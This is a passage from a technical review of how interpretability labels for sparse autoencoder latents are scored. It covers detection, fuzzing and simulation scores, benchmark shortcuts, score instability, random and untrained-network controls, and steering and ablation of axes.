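Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted texts. The rank correlation between these ratings and the scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is decent agreement about whether a label fits, but the raters weren't judging whether the label names one concept.

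### Labels that list several concepts

A label that simply lists an axis's triggers can match it perfectly, as "Socrates or Los Angeles" did, and these tests reward such lists. Take an axis that is active equally often on mentions of Socrates, Los Angeles, sourdough, tax law and lighthouses, and on nothing else. A careful scorer with a label listing all five would get 100% on detection, the same as a scorer with the label "poodles" for a latent that is active only on poodles. Given just one of the five triggers, it would accept 20% of the activating snippets and none of the others:

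$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12(0.2 + 1) = 60\%$$

The score is right to favour the list, which is the better description. The mistake is to take 100% as evidence of monosemanticity.

In an example from Paulo and colleagues, an explainer was given only the examples that activated a latent most strongly. It labelled the latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, and this label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When given examples from the whole activation range, the explainer added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" (the television character), and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. Under the higher-scoring label, the latent looks more like a detector of the letters "buff" than a concept of separation.

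The explainer's prompt includes an instruction not to list possible interpretations, but the scores don't penalize length. A tester can check a list by scoring its parts separately. If one part scores nearly as well as the whole list, the rest is padding. If each part accounts for different activations, the tester still has to decide whether the parts belong to one concept, for example by looking for a shared property that predicts new cases.

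### Labels that are too broad

A label can also score well when it covers far more than the axis responds to. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Bills and colleagues. A neuron is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covers every "stop" gets a high simulation score.

Gao and colleagues say that such labels have good recall but poor precision. They treat the label as a detector of the activation, so their precision and recall are swapped relative to those of an axis. As a detector of the word "stop", the neuron has perfect precision and poor recall.

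The test set is unlikely to reveal the problem because "stop" is rare in random text. Suppose that one token in 5,000 is "stop", that one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't", and that the test uses five random sequences of 64 tokens. Those 320 tokens would contain about 0.06 counterexamples on average, so roughly 94% of test sets would contain none. On ordinary text, though, nine in ten of the activations predicted from the label would be wrong.

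Detection with random negatives has the same weakness. A hundred non-activating snippets of 32 tokens would contain about 0.6 counterexamples, so the label would score 99.7%. The score would fall to 75% if half of the negatives contained an ordinary "stop", and to 50%, the same as guessing, if all of them did.

The tester needs negative examples that nearly fit the label. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding them by using latents with decoder directions similar to that of the latent under test, and note earlier work in which many labels couldn't distinguish between such latents. Random negatives become less useful as SAEs grow, because the latents get more specific and a random sample contains fewer near misses.

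Gao and colleagues tried generating labels with Neuron to Graph (N2G), which needs less computation. It removes tokens from the start of an activating text for as long as the latent stays active, then tests which of the remaining tokens can change without deactivating it. This produces token patterns with wildcards, which a program can check against any amount of text. The patterns predicted activation with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one latent, and 0.06 and 0.05 for another. N2G can detect the "don't stop" mistake, but token patterns describe something like sarcasm poorly.

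Showing the explainer more of the activation range can also produce a poor label. One latent in Paulo and colleagues' study responded to descriptions of food, often leftovers, and a label written from its strongest examples scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. With examples from the whole range, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. It makes sense to write several labels from different samples, then score them all on examples from the whole range.

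Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had already tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the strings that fit its label and on no others, and found high error rates even for the labels with the highest confidence.

### Several labels for one axis

Some methods give up on finding one label for each axis. PRISM, for example, always writes five.

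*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write broad explanations of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, then split them into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in Python code comments". A program groups conditions with similar meanings and picks a representative from each group, so the number of representatives can vary between neurons. Another language model then rewrites each representative for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions a round and keeping the one with the best simulation score.

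Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 labels each, depending on the layer, and those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged between 2.2 and 2.5. Rewriting raised the average simulation score by 0.05 to 0.10 over NeuronScope's own unrefined labels in every layer tested. This shows that rewriting helps, but not that several labels are better than one. Choosing the best of many versions can also raise a score by luck, unless the final test uses texts that weren't used to make the choice.

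The number of labels a neuron gets can differ from the number of concepts it represents. NeuronScope groups pieces of written explanations rather than the activating texts, so a wordier explainer could produce more groups. One Llama neuron has three labels: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a notable institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These describe nested sets of place names, which could all belong to one concept at different levels of detail. Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more meanings than most neurons.

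Multiple labels are still useful as candidates to test. For each label, a tester can collect new examples and check how often the axis is active on them, discarding any label that fails. If two labels pass, the tester then checks whether a single description covers both without also covering inputs on which the axis is inactive.

### Ranking examples by activation

Detection and fuzzing ignore how strongly an axis is active. Simulation takes this into account, but Bills and colleagues' version measures activations in steps up to the axis's maximum, so an outlier can hide differences among the other activations. If one activation reaches 50 and the rest stay below 5, a ten-step scale puts nearly all of them in the same step.

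Zhang and Wang propose a test called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation) that avoids this. They divide inputs into low, medium and high groups based on the latent's distribution of activations. For each question, they give a language model one example from each group, without the activations, and it uses the label to rank the three examples. Only the exact order counts as correct, so random guessing succeeds one time in six.

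DAME detects errors that yes-or-no tests miss. Zhang and Wang made 80 synthetic latents and, for each, compared a correct label with one that swapped the high and medium activations. DAME scored the correct label higher in all 80 cases. Scoring by predicting activation in steps did so in 67 cases, and yes-or-no scoring did so in at most 22.

Zhang and Wang then applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs, sampling over 28,000 latents. They ranked each SAE's latents by dominance, the average share of an input's total activation that a latent accounts for. The most dominant quarter had an average accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. They conclude that the latents that matter most are systematically less monosemantic.

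The gap is only 2.3 percentage points, or about one extra wrong answer in every 43 questions. The p-value is tiny ($7 \times 10^{-8}$), but that mainly reflects the number of SAEs. About 35% of the SAEs didn't show a gap in this direction. The gap also varied by type of SAE, from 5.9 points for BatchTopK to a statistically insignificant 1.7 points the other way for Gated SAEs. The average gap persisted when the researchers allowed longer labels, compared latents that were active equally often, or changed the language models. It is probably real, but it's too small to help much in judging any particular latent.

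DAME also measures something other than monosemanticity. Suppose a latent is strongly active on Socrates, moderately active on Los Angeles and inactive on everything else. With the label "Socrates and, more weakly, Los Angeles", a scorer could rank every set of examples correctly. Suppose another latent is active only on poodles, but its strength varies for reasons that no short label captures. If the high and medium examples are both plainly about poodles and the low one isn't, the scorer has to guess the order of the first two. The scorer's expected accuracy is then 50%, so the polysemantic latent scores much higher than the monosemantic one.

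### Test items that reveal the answer

A scorer could sometimes do very well without reading the label, just by checking whether the middle token is marked. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small. The activating snippets are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the ninth token, which is the middle one. The marks in activating snippets therefore usually include the middle token, while those in the other snippets almost never do.

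Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

The 0.979 score depends on marks that Chen had to rebuild from the scoring code, because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. Chen also had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. When Chen instead assumed random positions for the marks in non-activating snippets, the rule scored 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. A second rule avoids this problem because it uses only the number of marks, not their positions. Non-activating snippets had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9, and this rule scored 0.969.

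Other test sets have similar flaws:

- In 27 newer Neuronpedia runs, on 12 latents of Gemma-2-2B, the strongest activation can be anywhere in the snippet. The middle-token rule scored only 0.552, but the counting rule scored 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models.
- Delphi, the public code that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work, always marks the same position in non-activating snippets. A rule based on that position scored 0.978.
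- The simulation data that OpenAI released lists each neuron's five top-activating sequences first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it couldn't have used this rule.

This does not prove that the language models took the shortcuts. For the first 50 GPT-2 latents, each scorer had just 16 items on which the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the scorers rarely made the same mistake. It is unclear whether the number of marks influenced them.

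Chen also found no evidence that the flaws change which latents score highest. A commercial model called Jev simulated 49 latents on the stored snippets and again on ordinary web text, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the web passages were also longer and had a different mix of activating and random text. With one scorer and 49 latents, Chen could have missed a modest change in the ranking.

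As a remedy, Chen proposes cutting snippets at random distances from the strongest activation and giving non-activating snippets the same pattern of marks as activating ones. Chen built snippets using the first change but only worked out the mathematics for the second. On the randomly cut snippets, always predicting activity at the single best position gave a correlation of 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the latents, so it must have been using the labels.

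New snippets should also keep the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Without it, the first ordinary token had a median of 84% of the SAE's activation, and the activations no longer matched Neuronpedia's.

Chen recommends publishing every label score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label. The comparison is easy to make, and without it a balanced accuracy of 0.84 is hard to interpret. A score with shuffled labels is just as useful because it shows how much of the result depends on the label.

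### Scores that change with the settings

Even with well-made test items, the same latent can get a different score on each run. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one setting at a time on SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

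$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a latent}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that every latent keeps its score when the setting changes, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
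| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection scores were the most stable overall. Fuzzing scores changed a lot even when a label was only reworded, which is worrying because fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. All three tests were unstable when the researchers drew different examples from the same corpus. Score changes between corpora are harder to interpret, because a latent for programming might really be less interpretable on Wikipedia.

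These settings together accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59%, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Small differences between SAEs in different papers may therefore come from the test settings.

On Pythia, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But the ten highest-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict, for both simulation and detection. Even modest noise can produce a low ICC if most latents are about equally easy to label. Whether the noise is large or modest, a list of "the ten most interpretable latents" from one run is unreliable.

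Averaging over several draws helps if there is some signal to begin with. The average of $n$ draws has a reliability of

$$\frac{n \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (n-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

For detection, averaging about five draws on Pythia and 13 on Apertus would bring the intraclass correlation (ICC) to 0.5. For simulation, the ICC was about zero, so averaging is unlikely to help.

The study used one scorer, one layer per model and at most 267 latents per condition, so its exact percentages may not carry over to other setups. Van der Ben and colleagues still make a sensible recommendation, which is to repeat the test with new draws and report the ICC, corpus, sampling method and explainer before comparing scores. Comparing the labels isn't a substitute for repeating the test, because the labels stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed.

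### A bad label or a bad axis

A low score can come from a problem with the label or with the axis, and the tester has to work out which. To tell these cases apart, FADE, a framework by Bruno Puri and colleagues, uses four measures, which *Semantic Regexes* (2025) lists as clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. Purity, for example, is high if the strongest activations occur only on the labelled concept. But van der Ben and colleagues found that purity is also very sensitive to which examples are randomly drawn.

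Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, bring people back into the process. Their tool shows an expert a latent's examples from four parts of its activation range, labels from three language models, and three scores for each label. The expert puts the latent in one of five categories:

| Category | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Well-explained | Nothing |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a visible pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix |
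| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern |
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily |

A better explainer might fix the second and third categories, which are failures of the label, but rewriting the label won't help with the last two, which are failures of the SAE.

Three experts each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on Gemma-2-9B. Each sorted 85 to 106 latents into the five categories by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. In the results, 45–51% of latents were well-explained and 43–46% were noisy. Only 5–9% had a label that missed a visible pattern, so most of the failures seemed to come from the latents themselves rather than their labels.

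Score thresholds rated the latents much more favorably than experts did. On a reference set of 233 latents, the thresholds classified 58% of the noisy latents as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as noisy, compared with 67–87% for the experts. A label can therefore score well even when a person sees no pattern in the latent's activations.

The percentages for the whole SAE are rough, because the classifier's labels agreed poorly with the reference set. One of the researchers also chose the final labels in that set, with help from a language model, so it isn't an independent standard. Some latents in the noisy category may be polysemantic, and Kim and colleagues suggest that these could need their own category.

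People can also miss a pattern. One expert read the label "missing" before looking at a latent's examples, searched for that idea and found few matches. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases like "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to "well-explained". The two experts who studied the examples before the labels didn't have this problem.

For some latents, the label should describe their effect on the model's output rather than the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one such latent in Gemma 2 9B, with a detection score of only 0.6 and no simple description of the texts that activate it. When they activated it themselves, the model produced words associated with reputation.

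## Comparing scores with random and synthetic controls

Bolukbasi and colleagues discovered that top examples in BERT could mislead partly because they also tried random directions. Scores need the same treatment. An average of 0.87 on an interpretability test sounds high, but it means little until we know what an SAE that had learned nothing would get. Shi and colleagues argue that any claim about a latent needs a reference for the property claimed, and researchers use three controls to provide one:

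| Control | What it removes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| An SAE with random weights frozen in place | The SAE's learned directions | Whether learning them improved the score |
| An SAE trained on a randomly initialised network | The network's training | Whether the score depends on anything the network learned |
| Synthetic data built from known directions | Uncertainty about the right answer | Whether the SAE found the true directions |

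### Freezing part of an SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent's decoder direction stays at its random starting point. The encoder, which determines when the latent is active, still learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point has to stay at or above 0.8. The encoder learns here too.
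- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and decoder directions learn.

In the paper's main comparisons, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On sparse probing with one latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. On causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city, without altering others, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

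No single random SAE achieved all three results, because the paper compares the trained SAE with the best restricted version on each score. These are the fuller results for one SAE design, with about 160 of its 73,728 latents active per token:

| Score | Trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
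| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Causal editing was much worse with a completely frozen decoder. Even the frozen directions in this table weren't fully independent of the data, since the researchers drew them to match the covariance of real activations.

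Across two SAE designs and three model layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each average came from only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs were equally good. Causal-editing scores on Gemma's layer 12 varied so much between runs that a gap had to reach about 0.08 to be significant.

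Some of the ties in causal editing arose because neither the trained nor the restricted SAEs edited well. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it preserves the others, so an edit that did nothing could score (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In the other two layers tested, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 and the restricted ones 0.48–0.52. The comparison in those layers therefore provides little evidence about directions.

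### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

A cosine of 0.8 with a random direction sounds nearly random, but it leaves a lot of room. Let $r$ be a latent's starting direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. The latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

This is still a unit vector, and its cosine with $u$ is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can raise a soft-frozen latent's cosine with a useful direction to about 30 times the chance level. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the probability of any soft-frozen latent being able to match a given direction exactly is below $10^{-315}$, but a latent doesn't need an exact match to be useful for editing.

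The researchers also tried stricter limits. Adding the SAE whose directions couldn't move at all (here with starting directions drawn uniformly, as in the soft-frozen versions) completes the series:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
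| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Explained variance and causal editing scores both fall sharply when the decoder directions can no longer adjust at all. So I think the 0.73 shows that slightly adjusted random directions are good enough for editing, not that random directions are as good as learned ones. Probing scores barely change, which suggests that probing doesn't measure the decoder directions at all.

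### Which half of the SAE a score depends on

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) confirms this suspicion by auditing SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. In one check, Chanin took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder directions among the latents, so that each latent was active on the same tokens as before but contributed the wrong direction. In another, Chanin replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and set one threshold so that about as many latents were active per token as before.

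| SAE | Automated interpretability | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruined causal editing but did not change the interpretability or probing scores, because those use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. A frozen decoder is therefore a weak control for these two scores, since the encoder can still learn.

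A frozen encoder is the better control for those scores, and the gaps are larger with it. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder latents that Korznikov and colleagues tested scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Chanin's random SAE also scored clearly worse than the original, but its scores of 0.694 and 0.744 are high enough that someone who saw them alone might think it had learned something.

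### SAEs trained on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used randomized networks as controls, whereas controls that freeze part of an SAE still use activations from a trained network. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions used the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings (the vectors for individual tokens).

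The researchers labelled 100 latents per SAE and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that a trained one-layer model was easy to distinguish from a random one by its interpretability scores.

This is less strange than it sounds, because a random network still receives real text. Suppose a token's vector is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ contains mostly zeros. A random weight matrix $W$ turns it into

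$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The sparse values $z$ are the same even though the directions have changed. An SAE can therefore find a latent active on the token "poodle" in an untrained network, and a label like "the word 'poodle'" would be correct. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that random layers can also make activations sparser, but they don't know which effect matters more in transformers.

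Their measurements support the idea that the random networks' latents mostly track tokens. For each latent, they calculated each token's share of the total activation on the latent's top examples, then took the entropy of those shares. A latent active only on "poodle" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Latents from random networks generally had lower entropy than those from trained networks. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

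A concept that covers many different words is a harder test, because untrained embeddings give "poodle" and "beagle" unrelated vectors. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for such concepts in the raw coordinates of three newer models. Scores averaged 0.76–0.84 in the trained models and 0.60–0.68 in randomly initialised ones. An unsupervised search of the random models found only one candidate, a set of coordinates that responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

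Another way to tell the two kinds of network apart is to train the SAE again from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that latents from a random GPT-2 could also get high detection scores, but that they didn't reappear in a retrained SAE.

### Why board games gave the opposite result

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, found a large difference between trained and random networks. They used small language models trained on transcripts of chess or Othello games. A program can work out the board position, so the test needs neither written labels nor a language model to judge them. For each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", they found the latent with the highest F1 score, then averaged these scores to get the SAE's coverage.

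In chess, coverage was 0.48 for the trained network and 0.11 for a random one. In Othello, the scores were 0.52 and 0.27, respectively. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the whole board from latents that were at least 95% precise. The F1 was 0.85 for the trained chess network and 0.01 for the random one.

Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from board games because its concepts are naturally sparse. The choice of tokens probably matters too, because Karvonen and colleagues recorded chess activations only at the full stop before White's move. The current token is always the same, so a latent that only recognises that token can't distinguish one board position from another. To detect a knight on f3, the network has to combine information from earlier in the game.

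The size of the gap also depends on the fact being tested. These are coverage scores for some facts about the player whose turn it is:

| Fact | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Could give check next move | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Can still castle | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Some of these facts are easy to guess from how far the game has progressed or from simple patterns in the transcript, so Karvonen and colleagues excluded pieces on their starting squares from the main test. When those pieces were included, the F1 score for reconstructing the board from an SAE on the first layer rose from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer encodes very little about the board.

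Common facts also have a high floor. If a fact is true in a share $\pi$ of positions, a latent that is always active has perfect recall and a precision of $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

Always predicting that a fact is true gives an F1 of 0.52 if the fact is true 35% of the time, and 0.93 if it is true 87% of the time. The near ties in the first two rows may therefore partly reflect base rates. For "could give check", a linear classifier on the full activation vector had an F1 of 0.93 in the trained network and 0.19 in the random one. Training had clearly made this fact easier to decode, but no single latent captured it well.

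### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Even in chess, nobody knows which directions the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, combining about 20 at a time. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

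When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK, for example, found 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

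Good reconstruction is possible without the right directions because there are so many latents to choose from. Given 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for any vector will have a cosine of around 0.35 with it, which accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If we could keep removing 12% of what was left, 20 picks would account for

$$1 - 0.88^{20} \approx 92\%$$

Later picks would probably do somewhat worse, and an ordinary SAE has to learn all its latents at once. But 67% is not strong evidence that the directions are right.

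Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found this problem in SAEs that really do pick latents one at a time. These "matching pursuit" SAEs reconstructed the data well by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true ones. The benchmark has 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies like "animal" and "dog". It pairs each latent with a different true direction and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs:

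$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)} |d_j \cdot w_i|$$

Here $d_j$ is a latent's direction, $w_i$ is the true direction paired with it, and $n$ is the number of pairs. I estimate that random latents would score about 0.15. In Chanin's later audit, 35 trained SAEs scored between 0.56 and 0.79, so they had learned a lot but were far from perfect.

Synthetic benchmarks are more reliable for showing that an SAE design has problems than for estimating how well it works on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data had one active direction for every five dimensions, while their SAEs on Gemma had one active latent for every 14, so the synthetic data may have had unusually many directions active at once. But both benchmarks build their activations as sums of fixed directions, which is the situation SAEs are designed for, so failure on them still counts strongly against a design.

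### When a gap is only noise

A gap between an SAE and its control also has to be larger than the noise in the score. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores, two single runs have to differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

to count as different at the 95% level. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability with 1,000 latents and 0.035 for SAEBench's standard one-latent probing. A newer version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of five, brought it down to 0.004.

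Korznikov and colleagues compared interpretability using 200 latents and a single run. In Chanin's tests with that many latents, the standard deviation was about 0.01, so the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is only about twice that. It's probably real, but I wouldn't put much weight on its exact size.

Repeatable scores can still be wrong. Synthetic data let Chanin include a perfect SAE, whose latents were the true directions with their true values. One test, which deletes latents to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier, ranked this perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Another deletion test gave lower scores as SAEs trained for longer, at least when it deleted 50 or more latents. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests. Probing did much better, and its scores generally rose with the MCC. But with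 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate, so probing barely distinguished SAEs whose directions differed a lot in quality.

### What a near tie means

A near tie between a trained SAE and a random control might mean that the score is uninformative, so that almost anything would score well. It might also mean that the random axes are picking up real structure in the data.

Heap and colleagues tested whether an SAE trained on noise would also get good interpretability scores. They gave the trained network a new random vector for each occurrence of each token, so "poodle" had a different vector every time it appeared. Fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. Chen's shuffled labels also scored close to zero on simulation. These scores therefore do measure whether an axis responds consistently to something a label can describe.

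For untrained networks, the second reading looks right. The latents do detect tokens, so their high scores are correct, but those scores aren't evidence that the network learned the concept. The low-entropy latents and the collapse of chess coverage both fit this reading, since the tie disappears when recognising the current token isn't enough.

The frozen SAEs tie for a mixture of reasons. Random directions in a trained network can pick up structure that the network learned, and with 73,728 latents, some will match a given concept fairly well by chance. But several of the ties have other causes, such as a decoder that doesn't affect the score or directions that were still trainable. The two deletion tests don't measure the quality of an SAE's directions, because they penalise a perfect SAE.

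### Controls for a single axis

Most of these studies compare averages over whole SAEs. That isn't enough for someone with one latent and a label, since an SAE with a mediocre average can contain some excellent latents. The same controls work for a single axis with a few changes:

1. **Random directions.** Draw random directions in the same layer and give each a threshold that makes it active as often as the axis under test. Put them all through the same labelling and scoring. If $k$ of $n$ random directions score at least as high as the axis, report $(k+1)/(n+1)$. With 99 random directions and two that do as well, this is 3%.
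2. **The same amount of searching.** If the axis was the best of 16,384 latents, compare it with the best of 16,384 random ones. Even if only one random latent in 1,000 scores above 0.95, a set that size will contain about 16 of them.
3. **An untrained network.** Individual axes don't correspond between the two networks, so train an SAE on the untrained one and find its best latent for the same concept. A cheaper check is to see how well a rule based on the current token does.
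4. **A known failure.** Take two clean latents for unrelated concepts and add their activations together. If this artificial axis gets as high a score as the real one, the test can't detect polysemanticity.
5. **Repeats.** Score the axis again on new examples, and check whether a similar latent appears in an SAE trained from another random start.

The fourth control is the closest equivalent to synthetic data for a real axis, because the tester knows that the control has two meanings. It is also the only one of the five that directly tests monosemanticity. The others mostly test whether the axis is special.

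Suppose we run the second and third controls on the invented poodle latent, using captions that name a poodle and others that describe one without using the word:

| Axis | F1, poodle named | F1, poodle only described |
|---|---|---|
| Poodle latent | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Best latent in a random SAE of the same size | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Best latent from an untrained network | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The first column shows that the latent is a good detector, but an untrained network has one that is nearly as good, so this result supports at most the label "the word 'poodle'". The evidence that the network learned something about poodles is in the second column. If a tester published only the 0.90, readers could not tell which of these two claims it supported.

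A report on an axis should list the axis's score alongside each control's score on the same examples. It should also state how many random axes the tester tried, whether any score is the best of many, how much the scores vary between runs, and which parts of each control were still trainable.

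## Testing what the axis does in the network

An axis can track a concept with high precision and recall even if the network never uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen in GPT-2 small. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix of output weights, $W_{\text{out}}$, turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space therefore have no effect on anything later. Any direction $d$ within them satisfies $W_{\text{out}}d = 0$. The value along $d$ could separate poodles from other dogs perfectly, but changing it would never change the model's output.

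To find out whether the network uses an axis, the tester has to change the axis's value and see what happens.

### Three ways to change an axis

Let $x$ be an activation vector and $d$ a unit direction, so the axis currently has the value $d \cdot x$. **Ablation** replaces this value with a constant $c$:

$$x' = x + (c - d \cdot x)\,d$$

The constant that replaces the axis's value is usually zero or the axis's average over a dataset. For a sparse latent, the two are almost the same. For a neuron that is usually around 3, zero is an unusual value, but using the average isn't always less disruptive. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting a unit to its average damaged their image networks more than setting it to zero.

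**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction, with a strength $\alpha$ that the tester chooses:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

**Swapping** runs the network on a base input $b$ but gives the axis the value it had on a source input $s$:

$$x_b' = x_b + (d \cdot x_s - d \cdot x_b)\,d$$

A swap only uses values that the axis really takes, whereas steering can push it far outside its normal range.

For a neuron, these equations overwrite one number. For an SAE latent, the tester changes its activation from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ and adds $(f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$ to the activation vector. This preserves the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

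### What to expect if the axis has one use

If the network uses the invented poodle latent only to represent poodles, each intervention should have one kind of effect and leave other behaviour alone:

| Intervention | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Set the latent to zero on a poodle caption | Words about poodles become less likely | Grammar, and the rest of the scene |
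| Steer it upwards on a caption about ships | Poodles become more likely | How likely the model is to mention containers |
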